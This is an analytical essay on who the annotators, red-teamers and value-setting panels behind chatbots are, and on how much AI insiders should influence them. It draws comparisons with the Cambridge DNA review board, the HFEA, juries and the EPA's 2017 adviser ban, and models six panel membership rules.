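Most of the people who shape a chatbot's values never sit on a panel. When an annotator picks the gentler of two replies, that choice helps train the preference model to score replies. Red-teamers, who probe a model for harmful behaviour, influence it by deciding where to look. If none of them asks about medicines, the developer may not learn that the model recommends dangerous doses, and so may not fix it.

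Annotators and red-teamers don't deliberate or publish recommendations, so hardly anyone asks whether they have the right to decide. But whoever chooses them could exclude people who work in AI, just as the organiser of a panel could.

### The early annotators

OpenAI described its annotators in unusual detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors ranked responses to roughly 33,000 prompts, more than 800 per contractor. For most comparisons, OpenAI collected only one contractor's ranking. For an earlier OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of the data, according to *WebGPT* (2021).

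Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had selected them partly for agreeing with its own researchers. Candidates ranked sample responses and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers compared the results with their own answers, using a soft cut-off of 75% agreement. People from outside the AI field could join, but probably only if they judged text much as OpenAI's staff did.

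*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* took the opposite approach. In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries and living in 38, to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. Participants chose their own topics and got no guidelines on what made a reply good. The sample still leaned towards white, Western and educated people, and everyone in it spoke English.

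The researchers used these ratings to test what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. They drew 100 people at random from a representative American sample, picked the model those people rated highest on average, and checked how much the whole sample liked it. Then they repeated this with 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. People outside the choosing group tended to get a model they liked less. A good average can hide a loss to a minority. When white participants chose, the population as a whole did slightly better on average than when a representative group chose, but non-white participants did worse.

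Kirk and colleagues did not test a pool of AI professionals, but such a pool would probably have a similar effect wherever its members' tastes differ from other people's. Very small pools are also a concern, whoever is in them, because in the experiment groups of ten picked poor models more often than groups of 100.

### The move to paid specialists

A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have therefore spent billions of dollars on professionals who write down what good work looks like, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). Mercor, which supplies such data, has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. PYMNTS's *AI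 Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offer lawyers as much as $400 an hour and also look for doctors and engineers.

These specialists have more freedom than the contractors of 2022. A writer who goes by Katya in the 凤凰网 report joined several hundred people who made up questions for a chatbot, wrote the ideal answers, and listed in detail what made them ideal. Writing the criteria leaves more room for a person's own values than applying a company's criteria does.

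Most annotators and red-teamers are insiders in their own trade rather than in AI. A lawyer who writes criteria for legal advice knows what goes wrong when people represent themselves, but may also be too fond of answers that end with "consult a lawyer". Many also have reasons to resent the AI companies they work for, but they need the next contract. Katya took the job after losing her previous work to ChatGPT, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training, and they cancelled the project within days of her starting. Under those conditions, few people would argue with a company's idea of a good answer.

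Medicine provides the best public numbers. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of how well models handle conversations about health. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the company worked with 262 doctors across 60 countries. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the doctors wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Although HealthBench measures models rather than training them, developers work to improve the abilities they measure.

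The public now knows less about the annotators used in training than it did in 2022. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, examined the documentation of six model families from five companies, including GPT, Claude and Gemini. The early papers gave the number and background of the annotators, while the recent ones contained nothing about who they were. Some no longer mentioned human ratings, and models now generate much of the training data. Mercor's payroll suggests that developers still pay for human judgement, but outsiders have no way to find out how many of the people who provide it work in AI.

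### Who looks for harm

Developers use crowdworkers, invited specialists and their own staff as red-teamers, and some have opened their models to the public at events. They publish little about who takes part. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note in *STAR* that very few red-teaming reports even give the demographics of the people who judged the results.

Their own study at Google DeepMind is an exception. They recruited 313 people, of whom 225 tried to make a model break a rule and 286 judged the resulting conversations, with many doing both. They sorted samples of conversations from three red-teaming exercises into 20 topics, and did the same with conversations in which real users had flagged something they didn't want. The shares in the table come from their counts, with similar topics combined.

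| Topic | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Public event at the DEF CON hacker conference | DeepMind's recruits | Flagged by real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, drugs and other malicious use | 45% | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| Passwords and personal data | 3% | 25% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Racism, sexism and other group hatred | 15% | 7% | 51% | 6% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Everyday advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |

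The crowdworkers mostly tried to get help with crime, and a quarter of the conversations at a hacker conference were about passwords and private data. Hardly anyone in the three exercises explored everyday advice, the subject of 30% of the conversations users flagged. Users probably flagged some of those conversations because a reply was useless rather than harmful, so the gap in actual harm is likely smaller than the gap in the table.

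Who the red-teamers are explains only part of these differences. Weidinger and colleagues told each red-teamer which rule to attack and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Half of the conversations are about group hatred because of these instructions. Whoever writes the assignment can therefore have more influence over what a red team finds than its members do. In this case, the rules came from a company's content policy.

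### When experts and lay people judge the same replies

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of safety ratings that Google researchers collected for the same 350 chatbot conversations. One set came from in-house safety experts, who write the company's guidelines for raters. The other came from 123 Americans, whom the researchers recruited to vary by age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers discarded the work of 19 careless raters, which left 104 who had each judged every conversation.

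The expert label and the crowd's majority verdict differed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The insiders here were much stricter than the public, which counts against the assumption that company staff will label harmful conversations safe.

Part of the gap may come from counting the lay ratings by majority. If 45 of the 104 lay raters thought a conversation unsafe, it still counted as "safe". The experts may also have known the company's rules better. Under those rules, safety problems include not only danger to people but also a chatbot promoting a brand or taking a political side. When experts rated such replies "unsafe", they may only have meant that the replies broke company policy.

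DeepMind's study compared people by their own background instead of their job. Members of a group usually judged the conversations that attacked that group, but outsiders judged some of them too. Members said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders said so in 41%. For the stereotypes rule, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. (The paper's text gives the outsiders' combined rate as 30%, but its table gives 39%, and even that is hard to reconcile with 41% on each rule.) Members objected more often than outsiders to indirect references and to supposedly flattering stereotypes.

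As far as this study could detect, members of a group were not significantly better than outsiders at getting the model to say something hateful about that group. Their experience did affect how they judged the model's replies.

Experts also disagree among themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements in which 186 of the HealthBench doctors decided whether a reply met a criterion. Usually two doctors judged each case, and they split on 22.5% of cases. Since doctors ticked "met" about 77% of the time, two doctors ticking at random at that rate would disagree on

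$$2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$$

of cases. The real doctors did better than that, though not by as much as one might expect of people with the same training.

| Who agreed with whom | Size of the comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's contractors with each other | About 40 contractors | 73% |
| Contractors whom OpenAI had not screened, with each other | Not given | 77% |
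| WebGPT's researchers with its contractors | About 100 comparisons | 74% |
| Google's safety experts with the lay majority | 350 conversations, 104 lay raters | 66% |
| HealthBench's doctors with each other | 29,511 cases, 186 doctors | 77.5% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the groups by these figures. But no group comes close to full agreement, so changing who is in a pool can change what a model learns, even if everyone in it is competent.

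### Finding, judging and deciding

Whether insiders should be annotators and red-teamers is a hard question because the work combines finding harms, judging how bad they are, and deciding what the model should do instead.

Finding harms is the task that most needs insiders and where their bias does the least damage. A red team pools its findings rather than averaging them, so an engineer who thinks the public worries too much cannot outvote a nurse who has found a dangerous reply. The team also gains more from varied knowledge than from extra people with the same expertise. If an engineer has a 1% chance of noticing a certain dosing error and a pharmacist has a 50% chance, ten engineers would find it about 10% of the time, while nine engineers and a pharmacist would find it 54% of the time.

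AI insiders know things about models that a pharmacist doesn't. For example, a model may answer a short question well but give a bad answer late in a long conversation. Company staff can also test models before anyone else has access. But an employee who would rather not find a problem can avoid testing for it, and nobody will notice. The remedy is to add outsiders, including ordinary users, who seem to run into failures that red teams rarely look for.

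Judging how bad a harm is requires knowing what happens to people afterwards. Doctors and pharmacists know this about a wrong dose, and the people targeted by an insult know it about the insult. An AI engineer usually knows neither. The Google experts' strictness is some reason to keep safety staff involved, since a crowd's majority vote may miss real problems, but it doesn't show that the experts were right about the disputed conversations. DeepMind's procedure is a sensible way to handle such cases. When two judges disagreed strongly, a third read both sets of reasons and gave a verdict, and the researchers kept all three opinions on record.

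**Deciding what the model should do instead** is mostly a choice between values, and engineers have no special authority to make it. Their knowledge of whether a model can follow a proposed rule is still useful, but they can give it as witnesses without sitting on the panel.

### A chatbot and a tight chest

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since breakfast and asks whether it could be heartburn. The chatbot suggests an antacid.

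A doctor will see at once that the model should have asked about breathlessness and pain in the arm. An engineer might discover that it asks about these symptoms only when the man gives his age. A patient could notice that the reply used a word he didn't understand. Each has found a problem, so the developer should want all three on the red team.

Judging the reply requires estimating how many people who send such a message are having a heart attack, which doctors can do but the engineer and the patient can't. Doctors may still disagree about what should happen next. On the HealthBench criteria for referring people to emergency care, they disagreed with one another in 25.8% of cases, more often than average.

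More medical knowledge might not settle these disagreements. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that doctors disagreed less when judging within their own specialty, but the researchers had to infer the specialties, so this is a weak test. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the user's question was ambiguous or left out information, but were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Unclear or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation, but the finding fits the idea that doctors differ over how to respond to someone who has said too little. One would answer cautiously and another would ask first.

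OpenAI recruited the doctors for their medical knowledge, but a good part of their work was also to say how a chatbot should behave. The researchers had three language models sort the grading criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, with normative criteria being those that depend on a judgement about what a reply ought to be like. By majority vote, about 70% were normative. The three models' individual figures ranged from 71% to 91%, so the exact share is doubtful, but all were well above half.

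The values enter most directly through the points. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion has a positive or negative score, and a reply's total depends on which criteria it meets. Suppose reply A tells the man to call an ambulance immediately, while reply B calmly asks him two questions first. The points in the table are invented.

| Criterion | Which reply meets it | Doctors' points | Patients' points |
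|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | A | 8 | 5 |
| Asks about breathlessness and arm pain | B | 4 | 4 |
| Uses calm, plain language | B | 2 | 4 |

A wins 8 to 6 with the doctors' points, while B wins 8 to 5 with the patients' points. Both groups accept the same criteria and medical facts, but they would train different chatbots.

A developer could therefore split the job. Doctors would write the criteria and estimate the risks, and a group of lay people would set the points after hearing those estimates. The doctors might estimate, for instance, that one in 200 people who send this message is having a heart attack. If the lay group thinks missing a heart attack is 1,000 times worse than a needless trip to hospital, they should want the chatbot to send everyone. If they think it is 50 times worse, they should want it to ask questions first. Doctors could belong to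 this group in proportion to their share of the population, since they are patients too. They shouldn't fill it, because they may be thinking of crowded emergency rooms or of being sued, rather than the ambulance bill that worries the man with the tight chest.

### Whose values a lay annotator applies

A serious objection to focusing on who the annotators are is that lay annotators who follow a company's guidelines apply the company's values. A pool with no insiders may therefore still teach a model what insiders want.

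In 2022, OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", because they had written the contractors' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers could reverse these priorities by changing the instructions, without the contractors changing their minds about anything.

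Other companies may have selected for agreement as well. Meta tested candidates for its Llama 2 project on how well they matched its guidelines on sensitive topics, but it is unclear from the documentation whether the people who ranked responses took this test. Chalkidis concludes that guidelines and training heavily steer annotators, though annotators still have a good deal of discretion.

The WebGPT figures are consistent with the objection. Researchers agreed with contractors 74% of the time, and contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time, so replacing a contractor with a researcher would apparently have made little difference to the data, at least for people who had gone through the same instructions and a paid trial. But guidelines only limit the influence of an annotator's values. About a quarter of the WebGPT judgements were still in dispute, and in the Google study, lay raters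 who answered the company's own list of safety questions reached a different verdict from its experts on a third of the conversations.

The objection is mostly right about pools that work from detailed instructions, where a ban on AI workers would achieve little. It is weaker for specialists like Katya, who write the criteria themselves. If lay annotators can apply a company's values by following its guidelines, engineers can apply the public's values in the same way. A public panel could write or approve the guidelines, and it would then matter much less who applied them.

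The alternative is to drop the guidelines, as PRISM did. That lets people rate as they like, but they still disagree. Even the most popular model in the American sample was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others. Someone still has to decide whose ratings should prevail, and without written rules that decision is harder for the public to see.

A panel that approved the guidelines would also need some control over what is added to them later. Annotators constantly meet cases that the text doesn't cover, and each answer they get in the chat room is in effect a new rule. If a company's researchers give all those answers, they will gradually regain control of the guidelines. The company could publish the answers and send those that depend on values back to the panel, leaving its engineers to handle the rest.

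## Membership rules in other institutions and what followed

Value-setting panels for AI are too new to show the long-term effects of membership rules. But other institutions have long had to decide whether the people who know a subject best, and often profit from it, may help govern it. Some excluded researchers, some limited their seats, and one US agency barred scientists who received its funding while admitting those who worked for the companies it regulates.

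### A citizens' board for DNA research

In 1976, scientists at Harvard and MIT wanted to do recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Other scientists thought it might be dangerous. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

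Sullivan explained his reasoning in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people had wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. Others had wanted biologists and geneticists because the subject was so complex. Sullivan replied that the dispute had started among scientists, so he would struggle to find any who had not already taken a side. He also saw a problem with "scientists who have a self interest in experimentation controlling the experimentation".

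Sullivan wrote no formal exclusion rule. He picked nine residents himself and called them laymen, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents to Sit*. They included a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. None of them did scientific research, so the board had nobody who wanted to run the experiments, but it did have someone who understood what an escaped infection could do. An AI panel could similarly leave out machine-learning researchers but include a statistician or a computer security specialist.

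The board could request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT, ask for laboratory plans, and hire scientific consultants if Sullivan approved. He gave the members two months, but they took about four. Cambridge Day describes them meeting twice a week, working like a jury and hearing arguments from both sides. (It counts seven members, though reports from 1976 count nine.) Two meetings a week for four months would be around 35 meetings, compared with three weekends for the Snohomish County assembly on AI.

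The members agreed that the research should go ahead. The Harvard Crimson reports that they would allow it in laboratories at the third of four containment levels, under federal guidelines and some extra restrictions. The city's later regulations also went further than the federal guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine, they gave laboratory technicians representation on the universities' safety committees and required safety training for workers.

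George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board. Its decision had largely gone against one of them, so his praise is good evidence that the procedure was fair. Their praise does not show that the board did better without biologists, because Cambridge had no second board to compare it with.

The city also kept the knowledge its lay members had gained. By December 1977 it had another citizens' group, the Biohazards Committee, to oversee the research. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes three members of the original board advising the new committee on how to do its job. A developer that recruits a fresh panel for every consultation loses that experience.

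In Cambridge, as in AI, researchers had a stake in the answer and disagreed about the danger. Their disagreement helped the board, because each side had qualified people to argue for it. But the main question was a factual one about whether one kind of research could harm public health in the city. A panel on a chatbot's constitution faces dozens of questions about values, and for many of them nobody will have prepared an opposing case.

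### Reserved seats and closed offices

Britain chose to ration insiders' seats. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and embryo research across the UK, and a government minister appoints its members. A schedule to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, titled *The Authority*, identifies three groups of insiders:

- anyone who is, or has ever been, a registered doctor;
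- anyone who is or has been concerned with keeping or using eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body;
- anyone who is or has been directly concerned with commissioning or funding research of that kind, or who actively took part in a decision to do so.

Nobody in these groups can be chair or deputy chair. Of the other members, "at least one-third but fewer than half" must be insiders, including at least one doctor and at least one person from the second group.

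If there are 12 ordinary members, the minister must appoint four or five insiders. With the chair and deputy, there are 14 seats, of which insiders hold at most five, or 36%. Each of the five would need 1.8 times the weight of a lay member for the group to have half the influence. A lay majority rule would set only the upper limit. The lower limit guarantees that the HFEA has some members with inside knowledge of the work. The schedule gives no reason for either limit.

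Its definition of an insider has some odd results. A retired psychiatrist who never worked with embryos is barred from the chair for life, while a campaigner who has opposed embryo research for decades counts as a lay member and could become chair. An AI panel that copied the definition would likewise treat a university researcher as an insider and give a lay seat to a full-time campaigner for or against AI.

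The schedule also requires a member with an interest in a licence to disclose that interest and normally to stay out of both the discussion and the vote. If the member takes part anyway, the decision is void. This works because licences concern one applicant at a time. A panel on one company's model could use the same rule for that company's employees, but on a panel that wrote rules for every developer, the rule would exclude all developers' employees from nearly all the work.

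Lawmakers have amended other parts of the schedule but left the limits on insiders unchanged. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) still refers to the schedule for appointments, and a UK government recruitment notice uses the three groups to define a "Professional member". This is evidence that a mixed body can function for more than three decades, but not that it made better decisions than an all-lay body would have.

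Britain's Human Tissue Authority has a looser rule. *The human tissue authority*, a schedule to the law that created it, requires at least half the members to have no current or past professional interest in the activities the Authority oversees. Insiders could therefore hold as many as half the seats, which the HFEA's rule prevents.

Lay members have a much weaker guarantee on US research ethics boards, which review studies involving human participants. Section 46.107 of the federal research regulations requires each board to include at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no affiliation to the institution. Scientists from the institution can fill most of the other seats. These boards are a fair comparison for a panel that a developer runs with its own staff, because most board members may be colleagues of the researchers whose work they judge. One outsider on a board of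 12 has 8% of the votes and can question a decision but not block it. However, an ethics board applies existing rules to individual studies, while a value-setting panel helps write the rules.

### Professionals on juries

American courts used to excuse many professionals from jury service automatically. Mushlin's *Bound and Gagged* reports that states abolished most of these exemptions in the two decades before 2007, and that in New York alone they had covered a million people. According to Post, the aim was to make juries more representative. The exemptions had mostly spared busy people a chore, so their repeal doesn't show that lawmakers changed their minds about whether professionals were biased.

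More nurses and engineers now sit on juries in cases that involve their own field. Courts broadly agree that expertise alone does not justify a challenge for cause, in which a lawyer must give a reason for removing a juror. The lawyer has to show something more, such as bias towards one side. An AI panel that followed this approach would admit an engineer unless she had a stake in the outcome.

New York instructs jurors to keep their expertise out of deliberations because nobody can cross-examine a juror. The instruction for civil trials tells jurors that "you may not communicate any personal professional expertise you might have." The one for criminal trials tells them it would be wrong to use special expertise to introduce a fact that is not in evidence, or an opinion that other jurors could not draw from the evidence. Jurors may still use common sense and everyday experience.

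One of Mushlin's cases shows why courts worry about jurors sharing professional knowledge. A woman accused a man of kidnapping and assaulting her, but later withdrew her accusations and said acne had caused the bumps on her head. A doctor testified that this was possible. A nurse on the jury told the others that the bumps looked like those she had seen on victims of domestic violence, and the jury convicted. The nurse may well have been right, but the defence had no chance to question her.

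Under New York's instruction, the nurse would have had to keep this to herself. She could still have voted to convict because of what she knew, but the other jurors could not have examined her reason.

Mushlin surveyed leading jury consultants, who reported that professionals often sit on cases in their field and often play a pivotal part in deliberations. The consultants overwhelmingly doubted that telling these jurors to keep quiet would neutralise their influence. The consultants' impressions are weaker evidence than the recordings of Arizona juries, in which jurors who claimed expertise tended to be less partisan. Mushlin would let lawyers remove a juror for relevant expertise alone, but let any professional who stayed speak freely.

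The second half of that proposal suits AI panels better than the first. Organisers who admit an engineer gain little by telling her to hide what she knows, since they can check her claims with a witness before the vote. The line between expertise and everyday experience is even harder to draw for AI than for medicine. A teacher who has used a chatbot daily for three years may know more about how it fails than a programmer who has never used it.

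Juries differ from AI value-setting panels mainly in how they get their information. Jurors have to decide a case on evidence that both sides had a chance to contest. A value-setting panel has no such closed record, and its members are supposed to draw on their own experience, so excluding outside knowledge would defeat much of its purpose.

### Who may enter a citizens' assembly lottery

Like modern juries, citizens' assemblies usually start from the principle that anyone may serve. A guide by DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them, draws on almost 300 assemblies and recommends that everyone have an equal opportunity to become a member. It gives specialists other roles. A group of experts with different views assembles the briefing material, and members hear and question speakers, some of whom they choose. A separate team, independent of the authority that commissioned the assembly,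 should run the process.

The Dutch national assembly on electoral reform was an exception, because its organisers barred politicians, whose own seats were at stake. The closest match on an AI panel would be excluding employees of the developer whose model is under discussion. The Dutch example would not easily justify excluding university researchers, whose jobs seldom depend on what one chatbot may say.

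Politicians are also easier to identify than people with a stake in AI, because their jobs are on public record. The Dutch organisers had only one group to worry about, while an AI panel may have to consider AI companies' staff and investors, and people paid to campaign for tighter rules.

### The EPA's ban on its own grant recipients

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on pollution with the help of outside advisers. In October 2017 its head, Scott Pruitt, barred current holders of EPA research grants from the agency's advisory committees. The directive covered lead researchers, their co-investigators and anyone else "in a position that otherwise would reap substantial direct benefit" from a grant. It exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received EPA grants.

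Pruitt said he wanted advisers to be financially independent of the agency. According to EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), members of three committees had received more than $77 million in grants over three years while serving. The concern was reasonable, because part of an adviser's job is to tell the agency when its science is weak, and someone who hopes for another grant may hesitate. A payroll ban on an AI panel rests on much the same idea.

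The EPA already had a way of handling conflicts of interest. Judge Cote's 2020 opinion in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* describes how committee members disclosed their finances and stepped aside when their committee discussed their own research, and the public minutes recorded each withdrawal. Federal guidance said that a grant won in open, peer-reviewed competition should generally not raise doubts about a scientist's advice on other projects.

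The directive also placed no new limits on advisers funded by industry. *EPA Bars Grant Recipients from Serving on Science Advisory Panels* (Thomas, 2017) reports that Bill Foster, a physicist and member of Congress, objected to this in a letter that 61 colleagues also signed. The EPA's ordinary conflict-of-interest rules still applied to everyone in the table.

| Adviser | Who provides the money | Under the 2017 directive |
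|---|---|---|
| University scientist with an EPA grant | The regulator | Barred |
| State official whose agency has an EPA grant | The regulator | Exempt |
| Scientist employed by a chemical company | A company the EPA regulates | Admitted |
| Consultant with industrial clients | Companies the EPA may regulate | Admitted |

Within days, seven EPA advisers had stepped down to keep their grants and two had given up grants to stay, according to The Columbian's *Pruitt installs dozens of new EPA advisers*. One of the seven, the economist Robert Johnson, shared a grant of nearly $800,000 with researchers at several universities to study how people value clean rivers. Such a grant mostly pays for research, so its size overstates what an adviser stands to gain personally.

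Pruitt appointed 66 advisers to three committees, many of them from industry or state government. The chairs of all three had been academics. Thomas reports that their replacements were a toxicologist from the Texas environmental agency, a risk consultant and an executive at a waste company. GAO's *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), a report by Congress's auditors, shows how far academics' share of two committees fell:

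| Committee | Academics in January 2017 | Academics in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Science Advisory Board | 36 of 47 (77%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Board of Scientific Counselors | 11 of 17 (65%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |

The shares of academic members had barely changed in the equivalent period after the 2009 change of president. The EPA told the auditors that academics had held too many seats on the Science Advisory Board and that the agency had deliberately reduced the number to improve the balance.

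The ban was probably not the main cause of the fall in academic membership. The two boards lost 22 academics, so even if all seven early resignations came from those boards, they would account for less than a third of the drop. The directive also ruled out an unknown number of candidates with grants. But the EPA had stopped automatically renewing some members' terms months before the ban, and Pruitt chose the replacements. A developer that hand-picks its panel could shift the membership in the same way without banning anyone, which is a good reason to choose members by lottery.

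The agency also enforced the ban unevenly. In E&E News' *Uneven enforcement follows Pruitt edict on science panels*, members of only three of the dozen committees that reporters contacted said the EPA had checked whether they held grants. The agency was not always careful about other sources of money either. GAO examined 74 financial disclosure forms from new and reappointed advisers and found that no ethics official had signed off on 17 of them.

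Opponents of the directive filed three lawsuits. In February 2020, Judge Cote ruled that the ban was arbitrary because the EPA had given no example of a grant recipient offering biased advice and had not explained why stepping aside from particular discussions was no longer enough. The agency also had not worked out how many members the ban would remove or what they had in common, so it could not know whether the committees would still be balanced.

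A federal appeals court in Washington also ruled against the EPA that April. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA’s Science Mandates* explains that the judges faulted the agency for ignoring how its ban on grant recipients might affect its legal duty to use the best available science. But they did not rule that grant recipients must be allowed to serve. Justia's *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020) notes that they rejected the claim that the ban was illegal merely because it differed from the government's standard ethics rules. An agency with better evidence and a proper explanation might still be able to impose such a ban.

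The EPA (2020) decided not to appeal and returned to its earlier policy. But the court's decision did not require the agency to reopen any committee, so Pruitt's appointees could stay. A faulty membership rule can therefore keep affecting a panel's advice after a court has struck down the rule.

Later administrations have continued to replace advisers. In January 2025 the EPA dismissed the members of two science panels, including the Science Advisory Board, to "reset" them, according to The Hill's *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) reports that 21 of the 37 people appointed in April 2026 were academics and five were industry representatives. Academics made up 57% of the appointees, a higher share than in March 2018 but well below the 77% of January 2017.

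### How the definition of a conflict picks the panel

The EPA could call its directive an independence rule because it had chosen what advisers should be independent from. An AI panel has the same choice. Suppose ten AI insiders apply to join: four company engineers, four academics with government research grants and two researchers at safety charities.

| Money that counts as a conflict | Insiders who remain | Company engineers' share of them |
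|---|---|---|
| None | All ten | 40% |
| Pay from AI developers | Four academics, two charity researchers | 0% |
| Government research grants | Four engineers, two charity researchers | 67% |
| Donations to AI safety groups | Four engineers, four academics | 50% |

An organiser could defend any of these definitions as keeping people with a financial stake off the panel. Excluding people who receive government grants is closest to Pruitt's rule, and it leaves company engineers with two-thirds of the insiders' places. Excluding people paid by developers removes the engineers but leaves the charity researchers, who also have a financial stake. Counting all three kinds of money would treat the groups alike, but it would exclude all ten applicants.

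The EPA comparison is limited because the agency's advisers were supposed to judge scientific evidence. Johnson argued that a range of policy views matters for bodies that make policy, but not for boards that assess the science. A value-setting panel is closer to a policymaking body, so the EPA's argument about balance would be stronger there. That argument would also be a reason to limit every group with a stake, including the companies.

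Before adopting a definition, organisers can carry out the check that Cote found missing by applying the definition to a list of likely applicants, counting who would be left and seeing whether most of them have the same kind of employer or funder. If a rule removes mainly the industry's critics or mainly its staff, the organisers should be able to explain why that group's money is more likely to distort this particular decision.

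## Six membership rules compared on one panel

Suppose an AI developer asks a panel of 100 adults how far its chatbot may argue for political positions. The size is realistic because the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies* gives a usual range of 50 to 150 members. It puts the average at 85 members and nine days of meetings.

After the briefings, the members vote on a proposal that would require the chatbot to add the main opposing argument whenever a user asks for a one-sided political text, such as a speech against a new tax. We assume that 60% of the public would support this, but only 30% of AI insiders would. Most insiders expect users to delete the extra paragraph. They may well be right, but whether the chatbot should add it anyway is a question of value.

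Published guidance disagrees about whether insiders should be on the panel. The OECD's good practice principles, set out by Chwalisz in *5. Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, include giving everyone an equal opportunity to be selected. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* repeats this and recommends screening out only elected politicians. Involve's *3. Representative*, a British standard, is much stricter, saying members should have "no professional connection to the issue" and should not belong to a group campaigning on it. Read literally, that excludes AI engineers, party organisers and volunteers who campaign for stricter rules on chatbots. Involve also praises lotteries for giving every adult an equal chance of an invitation, but it doesn't seem to extend that equality to selection for the panel.

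The developer could choose among six rules:

1. *Full ban.* No insider may join or address the panel.
2. *Narrow-interest ban.* Nobody with a large personal stake in the outcome may join, whatever their job.
3. *Cap.* Insiders may hold up to a fixed number of seats, here three or ten.
4. *Lay majority.* Insiders may hold up to 49 seats.
5. *Witness-only.* Insiders may brief the panel and answer questions, but not deliberate or vote.
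6. *Open lottery.* Anyone the lottery selects may join.

### How many insiders it takes to change the result

The influence formula used earlier for smaller panels also applies here, and $w$ is again an insider's weight relative to a lay member's. If insiders hold a share $s$ of the influence, from 0 to 1, the weighted average support for the proposal is $60 - 30s$ per cent, which drops below half once $s$ exceeds a third. The table uses $w = 3$, a pessimistic guess, and $w = 1.27$, the lowest estimate of how much more often politicians spoke than citizens at the Irish convention.

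| Insiders among 100 members | Influence if $w$ = 3 | Support for the proposal | Influence if $w$ = 1.27 | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 8% | 57.5% | 4% | 58.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 52.5% | 12% | 56.3% |
| 15 | 35% | 49.6% | 18% | 54.5% |
| 33 | 60% | 42.1% | 38% | 48.5% |
| 49 | 74% | 37.7% | 55% | 43.5% |

It takes 15 insiders to turn the public's majority into a minority if each insider has a weight of 3, and 29 if each has a weight of 1.27. An organiser who wants to keep insiders' influence below 10% can seat at most three of them at the higher weight and eight at the lower. Good facilitation would therefore make room for five more insiders if it reduced their weight from 3 to 1.27.

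These figures are averages over many panels, and any one panel's result also depends on whom the lottery picks. If members' views vary independently, a panel with no insiders would reject the proposal, against the public's preference, about 2% of the time by chance. Three insiders with a weight of 3 raise that risk to about 7%, and ten raise it to about 32%, so a cap of ten is riskier than it looks in the table. With a weight of 1.27, the risk with ten insiders is about 10%.

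### The six rules side by side

Some entries in the next table follow from the arithmetic, and the rest are judgements. The last column is the least certain, because nobody has run the same AI panel under different rules and watched what the developer did.

| Rule | Insiders' influence ($w$ = 3) | Technical knowledge | Ease of evasion | Fairness to those excluded | Likely uptake by the developer |
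|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | None through membership | Low | Moderate, since applicants can hide their work | Poor | Low, since the developer can call the panel uninformed |
| Narrow-interest ban | Usually under 10% | Low unless the lottery picks an insider | Moderate, since shares and family ties are hard to check | Good if one threshold applies to everyone | Moderate |
| Cap | Up to 8% with three seats, 25% with ten | High if insiders fill the seats | Moderate, since undeclared insiders can take lay seats | Fairly good | Moderate to high |
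| Lay majority | Up to 74% | High | Easy, since the developer's allies can take lay seats | Good for insiders, poor for the public | High, perhaps for the wrong reasons |
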